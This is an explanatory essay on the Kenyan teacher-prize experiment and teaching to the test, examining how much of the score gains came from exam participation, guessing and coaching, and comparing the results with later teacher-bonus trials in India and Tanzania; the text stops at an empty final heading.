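# The Kenyan teacher incentive experiment and teaching to the test

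## What did the Kenyan programme reward, and how was it tested?

The Kenyan teacher incentive experiment was a trial of performance bonuses in 100 rural primary schools in Busia and Teso, two districts of western Kenya. In 1998 and 1999 a Dutch charity, International Child Support, offered teachers in 50 of the schools prizes based on their pupils' exam results. The other 50 schools were the comparison group. Supporters and critics of such bonuses both expect scores to rise, but they disagree about whether pupils learn more or only get better at the exam. The trial was an attempt to find out. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2003), in *Teacher Incentives*, set out the theory and many details of the design, and Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) revised the analysis in a journal article of the same title.

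An exam score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure, in this case what children know and can do. Goodhart's law is one of two well-known laws about what happens to proxies under pressure. It began as a remark about British monetary policy in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a paper dating from 1975 that reviewed the UK authorities' troubled experience with a system they adopted in 1971. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the remark that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In other words, a measure becomes less reliable once someone makes it a target.

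In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) went further with what is now called Campbell's law. He argued that the more people use an indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it should monitor. So a bonus might only make scores less informative, or it might also make teaching worse. Campbell thought that achievement tests could be good indicators as long as teachers aimed at general competence, but bad ones once the score became the aim. In one of his examples, contractors in Texarkana, in the United States, were paid by their pupils' score gains and taught them the answers to questions from the final test. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, which is a good reason to want a trial with a comparison group.

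### Teachers and exams in Busia and Teso

Kenyan teachers had little to gain from teaching well. The Ministry of Education set their pay by education and experience, and a powerful union and civil service rules made them hard to dismiss. On random visits, Glewwe and colleagues found about 20% of teachers absent from school, and observers who went to the classrooms found 27% missing. A handful of "ghost" teachers could not account for these absences, since Glewwe and colleagues estimated that even the median teacher was away 14 to 19% of the time. Illness probably could not account for them either, since staff of a non-profit organisation in the same area were absent about 6% of the time.

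Exams mattered a great deal. The national leaving exam at the end of grade 8, the KCPE (Kenyan Certificate of Primary Education), decided whether a pupil could enter secondary school, and which one, and its results were front-page news. Each October the districts also held a government exam in seven subjects for grades 4 to 8. They modelled it so closely on the KCPE that people called it the "mock". It was multiple choice, except in English, which had an essay.

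Many schools ran prep sessions, or "preps", which offered extra coaching in the evenings, at weekends and in the holidays. *Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2008) describes a mixture of ordinary class work and exam practice, such as going over old papers, with more exam practice than in a normal lesson. Preps typically took five hours a week in term and 25 in the holidays. Parents paid teachers a few US cents per term, and pupils who could not pay could still come.

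In some ways this was a promising place to try bonuses. Many teachers were absent, so there was plenty of room for more effort, and most teaching was by rote, so a bonus had little creativity to crowd out. But schools with weak oversight could also do worse things than teach to the test. They could raise the average score of the remaining pupils by making weak ones repeat a grade or pushing them out altogether.

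### The prizes

The charity gave goods rather than cash because it thought they were more culturally acceptable. First prize was a suit worth about $51, second prize was plates, glasses and cutlery ($43), third prize was a tea set ($34), and fourth prize was bed linen and a blanket ($26). The prizes were worth 21 to 43% of a typical teacher's monthly salary of about $119. That is only 2 to 4% of a year's salary, but it was in line with merit pay in the United States at the time.

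If a school won, every eligible teacher of grades 4 to 8 received the same prize, and the headmaster got a briefcase. Twelve schools won for the highest average scores and twelve for the greatest improvement since 1996, with three schools at each prize level in each category. No school could win in both categories, so 24 of the 50 schools won something, and most teachers had reason to think they had a chance.

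Group prizes encourage teachers to cooperate and give them no reason to undermine each other, but they also let a lazy teacher benefit from the others' work. Glewwe and colleagues thought this risk was small because the typical school had only 12 teachers, about half of them in the upper grades, and teachers could see each other's attendance every day.

When the charity announced the scheme in February 1998, it promised prizes for one year only. It later added a second. Under a permanent scheme, a school that improves this year makes next year's improvement prize harder to win. A temporary scheme mostly avoids this problem, but teachers who expect the prizes to stop have less reason to invest in learning that will show up in scores years later.

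### Rules against gaming

The charity wrote rules to block several ways of winning without teaching better. Only pupils on the school's roll in February 1998 counted, so a school could not recruit strong pupils for the exam. Only teachers who worked there in March 1998 could win, so nobody had a reason to transfer into a prize school. A pupil on the list who missed the exam still counted, with a score of 15 out of 100 in each multiple-choice subject and 0 in English. A pupil who guessed every multiple-choice answer would get about 25, so a school gained by having even its weakest pupils sit the exam.

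The prize formula that results is easy to write down. If *p* is the share of listed pupils who sit the exam and *A* is their average score over the seven subjects, the school's average is

*p* × *A* + (1 − *p*) × (6 × 15 + 0)/7,

and the last fraction is about 12.9. Suppose that 70% of pupils sit the exam and average 38, which was the mean score in 1999. The school gets 30.5 points. If it brings in another 10% of its pupils and they do as well as the rest, it gets 33.0. To gain those 2.5 points by better answers alone, the original 70% would have to score about 3.6 points more each.

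The rule that protected weak pupils also gave teachers an easy way to win a prize. Many pupils missed the government exam because it cost 120 shillings, about $2. A teacher who persuaded parents to pay the fee could raise the school's average even if pupils learned nothing more.

### Which schools got the offer

The Ministry of Education had identified all 100 schools as particularly in need of help, and their scores were below the district average. Most had already received textbooks or small grants from the charity. According to the 2003 paper, the schools were numbered in order of the year of that earlier aid, then by geographic division, then alphabetically, and the odd-numbered schools were assigned to the prize programme. Glewwe and colleagues call this selection random in their later papers.

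Choosing every other school from an alphabetical list is more predictable than a lottery, but a school's place in the alphabet seems unlikely to be connected with the quality of its teaching. The two groups were also similar beforehand. In both, 13% of pupils had dropped out in the year before the programme and 79% had sat the last government exam, and none of the baseline differences in scores or teacher behaviour was statistically significant.

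The charity gave preschool teachers at the comparison schools training, materials and higher pay on condition that they turned up. If this had also helped the upper grades, the prizes would have looked less effective than they were. Such a spillover seems unlikely, because preschools had their own staff and accounts, and the preschool programme did little even for the preschool children.

### Two kinds of effort

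Economists have a standard way of thinking about jobs in which an employer can measure only part of the work. It comes from Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which takes test-based pay for teachers as an early illustration. The 2003 paper on Kenya uses a special case of their model with two kinds of effort. Teaching effort, *e*, builds lasting learning. Signalling effort, *s*, raises only the next exam score. The employer sees neither of them, only the score *T*:

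*T* = *L*(*e*) + *s* + noise.

*L* is the pupils' learning. In the full version it also depends on teaching in earlier years, so good teaching goes on raising scores while signalling effort leaves nothing behind. Pay is *B* × *T*, where *B* is the size of the bonus per point, and the teacher bears a cost *C*(*e*, *s*) in time and trouble. A teacher who wants the most pay net of that cost will increase each kind of effort until one more unit costs as much as it earns:

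- for teaching, *B* × (extra learning per unit of *e*) = extra cost per unit of *e*
- for signalling, *B* = extra cost per unit of *s*

With no bonus, the left-hand sides are zero. Teachers still make some effort because they care about their pupils or like the work. A bonus adds a reward of *B* for every unit of signalling effort, so it always tempts teachers to do more of it. It also rewards teaching, but may change how hard teaching is. If coaching and teaching compete for the same hours, more coaching makes teaching harder. If the main burden is getting to school at all, a teacher who comes in to coach can also teach with little extra burden.

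An invented example shows how much hangs on this. Let *L* = 0.3*e*, so that a unit of teaching adds 0.3 to the next score where a unit of signalling adds 1. Let *B* = 1 and *C* = *e*²/2 + *s*²/2 + *c* × *e* × *s*, with *e* and *s* measured as changes from their levels without a bonus. The number *c*, which must lie between −1 and 1, is positive if the two efforts compete and negative if they help each other. The two conditions become 0.3 = *e* + *cs* and 1 = *s* + *ce*, and solving them gives

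*e* = (0.3 − *c*)/(1 − *c*²) and *s* = (1 − 0.3*c*)/(1 − *c*²).

| *c* | Change in teaching effort *e* | Change in signalling effort *s* | Change in learning, 0.3*e* | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.27 | 1.13 | −0.08 | 1.05 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 1.07 | 1.53 | 0.32 | 1.85 |

Signalling effort rises at every value of *c*, but teaching effort falls once *c* exceeds 0.3, because extra coaching then makes teaching harder by more than the reward for teaching makes up for. The score rises in every row, and by slightly more where learning falls than where learning stays the same, so a higher score on the rewarded exam is not enough to settle the dispute.

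The 2003 paper has a little evidence for the assumption that coaching raises scores much more than teaching does. It gives effects in standard deviations (SD), where 0.1 SD moves a middling pupil from the 50th to the 54th percentile. Coaching in one more of the year's six terms and holidays was associated with scores 0.044 SD higher. Teacher attendance 20 percentage points higher was associated with scores only 0.0115 SD higher, which is indistinguishable from zero. These are correlations, and attendance was measured on only a few visits, so measurement error alone would make it look less useful than it is. I think the results make the assumption plausible, but no more than that.

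### What the researchers measured

To work out which row of the table applied, the researchers needed indicators of teaching effort itself. They sent people to the schools unannounced to record which teachers were there, with two visits planned for 1997, five for 1998 and three for 1999. Trained observers sat in on one lesson per teacher per year and noted things like the use of the blackboard and the teacher's energy. Other staff asked a random selection of pupils whether they had had homework the day before. If prizes drew effort away from teaching, some of these indicators should fall, and if coaching and teaching went together, they should rise. The indicators are imperfect, since a teacher can be at school but in the staff room instead of the classroom, and may well behave differently when observed.

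Headmasters reported on prep sessions for each grade, in each term and holiday. We can use these reports to check whether signalling effort rose, but not to find out what happened to teaching, because signalling effort rises in all three rows of the table.

The pupils sat three kinds of exam, and prizes depended only on the government exam. The KCPE is so similar to that exam that coaching for one should help with the other, so it is a weak test of wider learning. It is a better check on cheating because it was more strictly supervised. The charity also set a free NGO exam for grades 3 to 8 that did not affect the prizes, and real learning should raise scores on it too.

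In 1998 the NGO exam was multiple choice, like the government exam, but in 1999 most of its questions asked pupils to fill in a blank, and it covered only English and maths. If pupils did better on the government exam than on the NGO exam in 1999, the reason could be the prizes, the format or the choice of subjects. Government exam results for 1998 cover only the 68 schools in Busia because, according to the 2010 article, Teso held no exam that year to spare parents the cost.

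Dropout was the outcome least related to exam technique. A child who stays in school because of the teachers' prizes gains something regardless of exam results, and the scoring rule for missed exams gave teachers a reason to keep children enrolled.

Finally, the researchers followed scores into 2000, after the prizes had ended. In the model, gains from teaching last and gains from signalling disappear immediately, so pupils from the prize schools should still be ahead in 2000 only if they had learned more. The 2003 paper acknowledges that this distinction, too, is less clear in practice. A pupil who has learned never to leave a multiple-choice question blank will keep the habit and continue to score higher without knowing more about the subject.

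## What did the prizes change?

Teachers in the prize schools responded to the offer. In 1999, the second year of the programme, those schools scored 0.215 standard deviations higher on the prize formula than the comparison schools. About two-thirds of that gain came from getting more pupils to sit the exam, and the rest from higher marks. Whether pupils learned anything extra is much less certain than most retellings suggest.

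The table gives the main estimates from the 2010 article by Glewwe and colleagues. Each figure is the gap between prize and comparison schools, with its standard error in brackets. The true effect usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate. The standard errors are large, despite tens of thousands of exam scores, because the study had only 100 schools and pupils at the same school share teachers. The exam scores are adjusted for each school's results before the programme.

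| Outcome | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 (no prizes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize formula, SD | 0.131 (0.079) | 0.215 (0.075) | 0.026 (0.060) |
| Sat the government exam, percentage points | 6.4 (3.8) | 7.0 (2.9) | −0.5 (2.8) |
| Dropped out, percentage points | −0.8 (1.2) | −0.8 (1.1) | 0.2 (0.9) |
| Government exam score, SD | 0.048 (0.061) | 0.136 (0.071) | 0.077 (0.071) |
| NGO exam score, SD | 0.046 (0.041) | −0.017 (0.064) | – |

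### More pupils at the exam

The prizes did not keep more children in school. The additional exam-takers were already enrolled and would otherwise have skipped the exam.

To see how much this helped, take the prize formula from the previous section, where *p* is the share of pupils who sit the exam, *A* is their average mark and an absent pupil counts as about 12.9. A small change in the school's average is then

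(*A* − 12.9) × (change in *p*) + *p* × (change in *A*).

In 1999 the average mark was 38, the standard deviation was 12.2 marks, and *p* was 0.59. The government exam gain of 0.136 SD is 1.66 marks. Dividing by 12.2 to get standard deviations gives

- extra exam-taking: (38 − 12.9) × 0.070 / 12.2 = 0.144
- higher marks: 0.59 × 1.66 / 12.2 = 0.080

The total is 0.224, close to the 0.215 that Glewwe and colleagues estimated directly. Exam-taking makes up 64% of the total, but this share is approximate. The true effect on participation could be anywhere from about 1 to 13 percentage points, so exam-taking could contribute from 0.03 to 0.26.

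Teachers might also have raised the average mark by recruiting only strong pupils to take the government exam. To check this, Glewwe and colleagues looked at the pupils who still skipped it in 1999, about 30% in the comparison schools and 20% in the prize schools. If teachers had recruited unusually strong or weak pupils, those who skipped the exam in the prize schools should have scored differently on the previous year's NGO exam from those who skipped it in the comparison schools. The difference was 0.065 SD and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

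The larger gain in 1999 may mean that teachers had learned how to win prizes. At the first award ceremony, some apparently discovered that absent pupils had hurt their chances. Glewwe and colleagues had stronger evidence for this explanation in their 2003 paper, where they estimated that the effect on participation grew from 6.0 to 10.8 percentage points. In the 2010 analysis, which covers more pupils, the effect barely grows.

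Sitting an exam gives a child practice for the KCPE, though it teaches very little and parents had to pay the fee. Glewwe and colleagues point out that children from better-off families already got such practice, so the prizes may have spread it more fairly.

### Rewarded and unrewarded exams

The usual evidence for teaching to the test is the contrast between scores on two exams in 1999. Pupils in prize schools scored 0.136 SD higher on the government exam, which counted toward the prizes, and 0.017 SD lower on the NGO exam, which did not. This evidence has several problems.

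The estimates are imprecise. The gain on the government exam is significant only at the 10% level, and the NGO exam result is compatible with a gain of up to about 0.11 SD. The gap between the two estimates is 0.153 SD. If their errors were independent, the gap's standard error would be about 0.096 SD, which would not rule out a true gap of zero. The errors are probably correlated because the same schools took both exams, but Glewwe and colleagues report that the difference is not statistically significant.

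The exams also differed in format. In 1998, when both were multiple choice, the estimated effects were almost identical, at 0.048 and 0.046 SD. The gap appeared in 1999, when the NGO exam switched mostly to fill-in answers. Pupils may have learned multiple-choice technique and little else, which would fit the theory of teaching to the test. But in that case the gap would come from the format, and a fill-in exam with prizes might have shown no gain either.

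The two exams also covered different subjects. The 1999 NGO exam tested only English and maths, while the government exam tested seven subjects. The 2003 paper reports that, after adjustment for pupils' earlier scores, the effect on the government exam was 0.341 SD in geography, history and Christian religion (a single subject), 0.206 in science, 0.150 in maths and −0.003 in English. The effects in English and maths average about 0.07 SD, roughly half the figure for all seven subjects, so comparing the exams on those two subjects alone shrinks the gap between them by about half.

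The KCPE did not count for prizes, yet grade 8 pupils in the prize schools scored 0.138 SD higher on it in 1998 (standard error 0.074) and 0.165 SD higher in 1999 (0.090). The 2003 paper describes both gains as significant at the 5% level in its text but at the 10% level in its table, which is consistent with the standard errors. With an adjustment for earlier scores, the gains are 0.104 and 0.152 SD, and neither is significant.

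Glewwe and colleagues were inconsistent in their 2008 version about whether KCPE scores rose. They reported gains significant at the 10% level, but wrote in their summary that scores had risen on the government exam and not on the KCPE. In the 2010 version, the KCPE results appear only in a footnote, which describes them as similar to the government exam results.

The evidence fits better with gains on exams of one type, whether or not they counted for prizes, than with gains on the rewarded exam alone. Coaching would produce this pattern because the government exam and the KCPE are so similar. Some pupils may therefore have benefited, since a higher KCPE score can get a child into secondary school. But if places are limited, another child may lose out, so Glewwe and colleagues regard scores gained by technique alone as a waste from society's point of view.

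### Guessing and cramming

The most direct evidence about technique comes from a few questions on the 1999 NGO English exam. The exam had 20 easy multiple-choice questions followed by 74 harder ones, 70 fill-in and only four multiple-choice. Pupils in prize schools were 3.6 percentage points more likely to get a hard multiple-choice question right (standard error 2.0) and 2.2 points more likely to get a fill-in question right (1.9). The difference between these effects was 1.5 points (0.7).

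In prep sessions, teachers told pupils never to leave a multiple-choice question blank. A guess is right about a quarter of the time, so one extra guess in every 17 questions would add about 1.5 marks out of 100 on a multiple-choice exam. The whole gain on the government exam was 1.66 marks, so extra guessing could in principle account for nearly all of it.

But four questions are weak evidence, and the data do not separate wrong answers from blanks. In 2008 Glewwe and colleagues also reported that randomly drawn exam papers had fewer blanks in the prize schools, but the difference fell just short of significance even at the 10% level. The results by subject also only partly fit the guessing theory. English, which had an essay, showed no gain on the government exam, as the theory predicts, but Swahili, which was multiple choice, showed almost none either.

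Cramming may also explain the gains. The largest were in geography, history and Christian religion, which involves a lot of memorisation. Science, which involves a fair amount, improved too. However, maths also improved, although it needs less memorisation. Home science and business education showed no significant gain, although the charity's staff put them among the subjects needing the most. Even if pupils did cram, they would have learned some of the material, at least for a while.

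### What teachers did differently

Researchers who visited unannounced found that teachers in the prize schools were no more likely to be present than those in the comparison schools. In 1999 the difference in attendance was 0.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7 points. A fall in absence from 20% to 15% would have been hard to detect, but the prizes clearly did not solve teacher absence.

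Pupils reported no increase in homework, although three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more. This discrepancy is a good reason not to rely on teachers' accounts of the programme. Observers saw no significant change in the use of blackboards or teaching aids, or in how energetic the teachers were. A joint test of attendance, homework and classroom behaviour found no effect.

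Prep sessions increased. Before the programme, headmasters reported them in about 40% of slots, where a slot is one grade in one term or holiday. The prize schools were 4.2 percentage points more likely to hold them in 1998 (standard error 3.7) and 7.4 points more likely in 1999 (standard error 3.4). The increase was mainly in the holidays, according to the 2003 paper. Headmasters may have exaggerated, but their questionnaire did not mention the prizes, so they had no obvious reason to.

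The trial can show that prizes led to more preps and probably to higher scores, but not that the extra preps raised the scores, because it assigned prizes to schools and left the preps up to them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2019) nevertheless wrote that teachers put more effort into test preparation, "which raised test scores", in its background paper for the economics prize that Kremer shared that year (the paper also credits the study to the wrong team, replacing Ilias with Sylvie Moulin).

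A rough calculation suggests that the extra preps were not enough to explain the gain on the government exam. An increase of 7.4 percentage points over a grade's six slots is 0.44 more slots a year. In the 2003 paper, each slot is correlated with scores 0.044 SD higher, so the extra slots would raise scores by about 0.02 SD, a seventh of the gain. The true effect of a slot could be larger, and the headmasters' reports did not capture any increase in the length or intensity of existing preps. Still, teachers may have done much of the coaching in ordinary lessons, or pupils may have tried harder on the day of the exam.

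Cheating probably explains little of the gain in scores. In 1998 the headmaster of one prize school arranged with the supervising teachers to let pupils cheat on the government exam. The charity disqualified the school for that year, and the researchers left out its 1998 scores. They found no cheating in the comparison schools. They also checked the answers for runs of questions that a whole class had got right, and found little sign of cheating. The gain was similar on the KCPE, which had stricter supervision, and this also suggests that cheating had little effect.

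The prizes did no visible harm to anything they did not reward. Attendance, homework and teaching methods got no worse, so there is no sign that coaching replaced teaching. Dropout did not rise, and grade repetition fell slightly, but not significantly. The study could have missed some harm, since the 1999 NGO result is compatible with a loss of up to about 0.14 SD as well as with a modest gain.

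### Did the gains last?

Many summaries of the trial say that the gains disappeared when the prizes stopped. That claim comes from the 2003 paper, where the estimated effect on the government exam in 2000 was −0.087 SD (standard error 0.083), or −0.008 (0.084) after adjusting for pupils' earlier scores. On the KCPE it was −0.009 (0.101). Glewwe and colleagues concluded that pupils had not retained their gains, and in 2008 they still treated this as strong evidence that teachers had worked only to raise short-run scores.

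By 2010, the estimated effect on the government exam in 2000 had changed to 0.090 SD (0.086), or 0.077 (0.071) with the adjustment, which is more than half of the 1999 gain. Glewwe and colleagues now wrote that they could not reject full retention, no retention or the normal fading of what pupils learn. The adjusted estimate uses over 33,000 scores, compared with about 5,300 in the old one, mainly because it adjusts for the earlier average scores of schools and grades and so does not need an earlier score for every pupil.

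Even the old figures did not justify the old conclusion, because pupils could have kept the whole gain from 1999. An estimate of −0.008 SD with a standard error of 0.084 is compatible with effects from about −0.17 to 0.16 SD, and the 1999 gain was 0.139 SD by the same method.

After the prizes stopped, scores on the prize formula fell almost to the level of the comparison schools, but this is weak evidence about learning. Teachers no longer had a reason to get additional pupils to the exam, and participation returned to normal. If the pupils who sat the exam kept a gain of 0.077 SD, the decomposition implies a formula gain of only about 0.035 SD, close to the observed 0.026 SD.

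The NGO exam might have helped to settle the matter, but only 27 of the schools took it in 2000, and its results were positive but far too imprecise to be useful. Glewwe and colleagues note that gains from other education programmes in the same part of Kenya lasted. That is a reason to expect real learning to show up a year later, but it doesn't make the estimates for this programme more precise.

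### How the stronger version spread

Kremer's short 2003 survey article, *Randomized Evaluations of Educational Programs in Developing Countries*, brought the claim that the prizes had no lasting effect to a wider audience. He wrote that scores rose at first but "then fell back to levels similar to the comparison group", and concluded that incentives based on test scores "had little impact in Kenya". This fairly reflected what he and his co-authors believed at the time. Pollock's blog post *Teaching to the Test* quoted the passage and drew a much broader lesson, that we should be wary of performance-based rewards in everything from schooling to health care.

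Mistakes are harder to excuse in later summaries, which could draw on the 2010 article. J-PAL's *Teacher Incentives Based on Students' Test Scores in Kenya*, a web page from a research network that promotes randomised trials, cites that article but states that the programme had no long-run impact on test scores, and infers that it had little or no effect on "actual learning". It also omits the finding that most of the gain on the prize formula came from exam participation. A 2013 summary with the same title by Innovations for Poverty Action, a research non-profit, draws the same conclusion in nearly the same words. Both summaries present an estimate too imprecise to show whether the gains lasted as evidence that they did not.

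The Center for Global Development, a think tank, gives a brief description that is closer to the 2010 article. It reports that pupils did better on the test that determined the rewards, but dropout and scores on other, unrelated exams did not improve. It also reports that prep sessions increased while teacher attendance did not. The word "unrelated" matters because the KCPE was unrewarded but closely related to the government exam, and scores on it seem to have risen by at least as much.

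## Have other teacher bonuses worked better, and why?

Some bonuses have worked better. Later trials in India and Tanzania raised scores on rewarded tests and, by smaller amounts, on tests that didn't count toward bonuses, but two trials in the United States found no effect. Comparing these trials helps show how much of the Kenyan result comes from rewarding scores in general and how much from that particular scheme, which was small and temporary, rewarded whole schools and used a predictable exam.

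The size of the prizes probably explains little of the difference in results. Averaged over winning and losing schools, the Kenyan prizes came to a little over 1% of a year's salary. The Indian and Rwandan schemes paid about 3% on average and the later Tanzanian one about 3.5%, which is still modest. In Tennessee, Springer and colleagues (2010) offered maths teachers up to $15,000 a year and found no effect.

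### Individual and group bonuses

Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, compared individual and group bonuses in 300 government primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. A lottery assigned 100 schools to each kind of bonus and 100 to a comparison group. Teachers earned 500 rupees for every percentage point by which average scores in maths and language rose, not counting the first five points in the first year. A typical salary was 8,000 rupees a month. Individual bonuses depended on the average for a teacher's own pupils, and group bonuses on the average for the whole school.

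A group bonus gives each teacher a much weaker incentive than an individual one, even in the average school, which had only three teachers. Suppose a teacher in a school with three classes of equal size raises her own class's average by an extra three points. Under the individual scheme, she gets 1,500 rupees. Under the group scheme, the school average rises by one point, so she and her two colleagues each get 500. Kenyan schools split the credit further, among about six teachers.

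After one year the two schemes had almost the same effect, 0.156 SD for individual bonuses and 0.141 for group bonuses. After two years the effects were 0.283 and 0.154, a difference significant only at the 10% level. Muralidharan's five-year follow-up, *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (2012), strengthens the case for individual bonuses. Pupils who spent all five years of primary school under them scored 0.54 SD higher in maths and 0.35 higher in language. The effects of group bonuses were always smaller, and were not significant for pupils with the full five years. Because the bonuses were still running, these figures measure the effect of long exposure and don't show how well gains last after the bonuses end.

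The group effect of 0.154 SD is close to the Kenyan gain of 0.136 SD on the government exam. Rewarding whole schools may therefore be one reason the Kenyan gain was modest, but it does not explain why the gain did not appear on the NGO exam.

Indian teachers also had less to gain from getting more pupils to the exam, which had been the easiest way to win a Kenyan prize. Outside teams gave the tests in the schools, and about 93% of pupils sat them in the first year, with no significant difference between the groups. The bonus formula counted a missing pupil as having made no progress or, in the second year, as having lost five points. It also capped every pupil's loss at five points, so a teacher never gained by keeping a weak pupil at home.

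### Unfamiliar questions and other subjects

The Indian trial produced much better evidence than the Kenyan one on whether pupils had learned more than exam technique. A professional testing firm wrote the tests, and about 30% of the questions were "conceptual", meaning they tested a textbook skill in an unfamiliar way. Pupils in the bonus schools improved on these about as much as on standard exercises. In the second year they gained 4.3 percentage points on questions repeated from an earlier test, which teachers could have drilled, and 3.9 points on new ones.

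The results by question format look surprisingly similar to the Kenyan ones. In the second-year language test, pupils in the Indian bonus schools gained 4.2 points on multiple-choice questions and 2.7 on the others. The gap is about as large as on the Kenyan NGO exam in English, so Indian pupils may have picked up some test-taking technique too. But the Indian trial was large enough to show that the gain on the other questions was real, while the Kenyan trial was too small to establish a similar gain. Part of the difference between the two trials' results may therefore be due to the Indian trial's greater precision.

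Indian pupils also did better in science and social studies, for which teachers earned no bonus. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found that the improvement in maths and language accounted for nearly all of this gain. A child who reads better can also learn more from a science book.

They suggest two reasons why bonuses may work well in such a setting. The first is that exam practice may produce some lasting learning, which their model allows but is otherwise similar to the one used for Kenya. If practice is nearly as useful as ordinary teaching, students lose little when teachers switch to it, and this may be true in India, where exams already dominate schooling. The second is that teachers were doing little to begin with. A national study had found a quarter of Indian teachers absent and fewer than half actually teaching, so a bonus could add a lot of effort even if it also shifted some effort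 toward exam practice. Low initial effort might explain why bonuses did more in India than in the United States, but not why they did more than in Kenya, where absence was nearly as high.

Teacher attendance did not improve in India either. Muralidharan and Sundararaman concluded that teachers worked harder once they were at school. That is plausible, but the evidence came partly from teachers' own reports, and teachers in Kenya reported assigning extra homework that their pupils had not noticed.

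### How much of the gain carries over?

Two trials in Tanzania compare rewarded and unrewarded tests more directly. One of them, reported in *Inputs, Incentives, and Complementarities in Education* (Mbiti, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2019), assigned 350 schools to receive grants, teacher bonuses, both or neither. Grants alone had no effect on test scores. Bonuses alone had some positive effect, and the two together raised scores by more than the sum of their separate effects. Teachers may need both books and a reason to try harder. The Kenyan prizes came without new money for materials, although most of the schools had received textbooks or grants earlier.

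*Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs*, by Mbiti, Romero and Schipper, reports the later trial, which compared two kinds of individual bonus in 180 schools. One paid teachers for each pupil who reached a fixed threshold, and the other paid according to pupils' rank. The table compares their second-year results with those from India and Kenya.

| Scheme | Rewarded test, SD | Unrewarded test, SD | What the unrewarded test covered |
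|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, school prizes | 0.136 | −0.017 | Two of the seven subjects, mostly fill-in questions |
| India, both bonuses together | 0.219 | 0.113 and 0.180 | Science and social studies |
| Tanzania, fixed thresholds | 0.22 | 0.095 | Similar content to the rewarded test |
| Tanzania, rank | 0.13 | 0.041 | Similar content to the rewarded test |

The estimated gain is smaller on the unrewarded test in every row. The Tanzanian figures are the most informative because the tests were so alike. More than half of the gain there disappeared on the unrewarded test, leaving 0.095 SD under the threshold scheme, which is statistically significant, and 0.041 SD under the rank scheme, which is not.

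Mbiti and colleagues think that pupils probably tried less hard on the test that carried no bonus. Effort can affect scores: Sievertsen (2022), in *Assessments in Education*, describes an experiment in which paying for correct answers raised the scores of American pupils, but not Chinese pupils, on a low-stakes test. In Tanzania, the comparison schools also took both tests, so a general lack of effort on the unrewarded one would not produce the gap. For effort to explain it, pupils in the bonus schools must have tried especially hard when their teachers' pay was at stake. If that is the whole explanation, the rewarded test exaggerated the gain in learning, but the extra effort took no time away from teaching.

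A similar gap appeared earlier in Kentucky, though not in a randomised trial. In the 1990s, the state began rewarding and penalising schools for their results on a new state test. Koretz and Barron (1998) found that pupils' maths gains on that test were about four times as large as their gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test with no consequences for schools.

### Could a better test solve the problem?

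The forum post *Learned helplessness about "teaching to the test"* asks why people do not simply fix the test. If an exam on the multiplication table always includes 5×5 and 7×8, teachers will drill those two answers. If examiners draw new problems at random every year, the best preparation is to teach the whole table. They can keep the exam equally hard each year by sorting problems by difficulty and drawing some from each group.

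Barlevy and Neal (2011) develop a more formal version of this idea in *Pay for Percentile*. They start from the problem that school authorities usually have to repeat some questions or formats to compare scores from year to year, which lets teachers coach for them. In Arizona, for example, some teachers responded to high-stakes testing by setting only maths story problems in the format of one particular test.

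Their solution is to pay teachers according to their pupils' rank. The authority groups pupils who start the year at the same level in similar classrooms, ranks the pupils within each group by a year-end test, and pays teachers in proportion to their pupils' percentiles. A percentile is the share of comparable pupils whom a child has matched or beaten, so each teacher in effect competes in many small contests with colleagues who teach similar children.

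A simple model shows how large the payment should be. A pupil's final achievement is

*g*(*a*) + *t* + *αe* + *ε*,

where *a* is the starting level, *t* is teaching for the whole class, *e* is individual tutoring, *α* is how productive tutoring is and *ε* is luck. When two pupils start level and their teachers make the same effort, a little more tutoring raises the chance of winning by *α* × *h*(0) per unit. Here *h*(0) is the probability density of a tie in luck, which is high when many contests are close. If a unit of achievement is worth *R* to society, a unit of tutoring is worth *αR*. A payment of *R*/*h*(0) per contest won therefore gives the teacher the right reward for tutoring, and the same payment works for whole-class teaching.

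The calculation uses only the order of the pupils' scores, not the gaps between them, so the authority can set a completely new test every year. Under the effort model used for Kenya, an unfamiliar test could make a harmful bonus useful. In the invented example where coaching and teaching compete strongly (*c* = 0.5), teaching effort fell by 0.27. If an unpredictable exam cut the value of a unit of coaching from 1 point to 0.4, teaching effort would rise by 0.13 instead.

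Rank-based pay has a mixed record. Mbiti and colleagues report that in China it beat two other ranking schemes, while in Uganda it helped only the top pupils in schools with textbooks. In their own trial, a simpler threshold scheme did at least as well. It led by 0.096 SD on the rewarded test, significant only at the 10% level, and by a nonsignificant 0.053 SD on the unrewarded one. Teachers may respond better to a clear target than to a contest against strangers, and those paid by rank expected bonuses 18% lower than those paid by threshold.

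When bonuses depend on fixed thresholds, teachers may neglect pupils who are sure to pass or sure to fail. The Tanzanian scheme used several thresholds per subject and paid more for skills that fewer pupils mastered, and after two years pupils at all starting levels had gained about equally. The trial compared two ways of turning scores into pay, and did not test whether a new and unpredictable exam stops coaching.

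A better test also costs more. The one in India required five outside evaluators per school and supervised central marking. In Kenya a $2 fee for a mostly multiple-choice exam was already keeping many pupils away. One commenter on the forum post points out that time limits are also partly a matter of cost, since somebody has to provide the room and the supervision. Another asks how a written test could show whether children have learned to make music or hold a conversation in Spanish. People also disagree about what schools should teach, so there may be no agreed target for the test. Barlevy and Neal accept that their scheme doesn't address cheating, or qualities such as curiosity that the curriculum may leave out.

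### Paying for what teachers do

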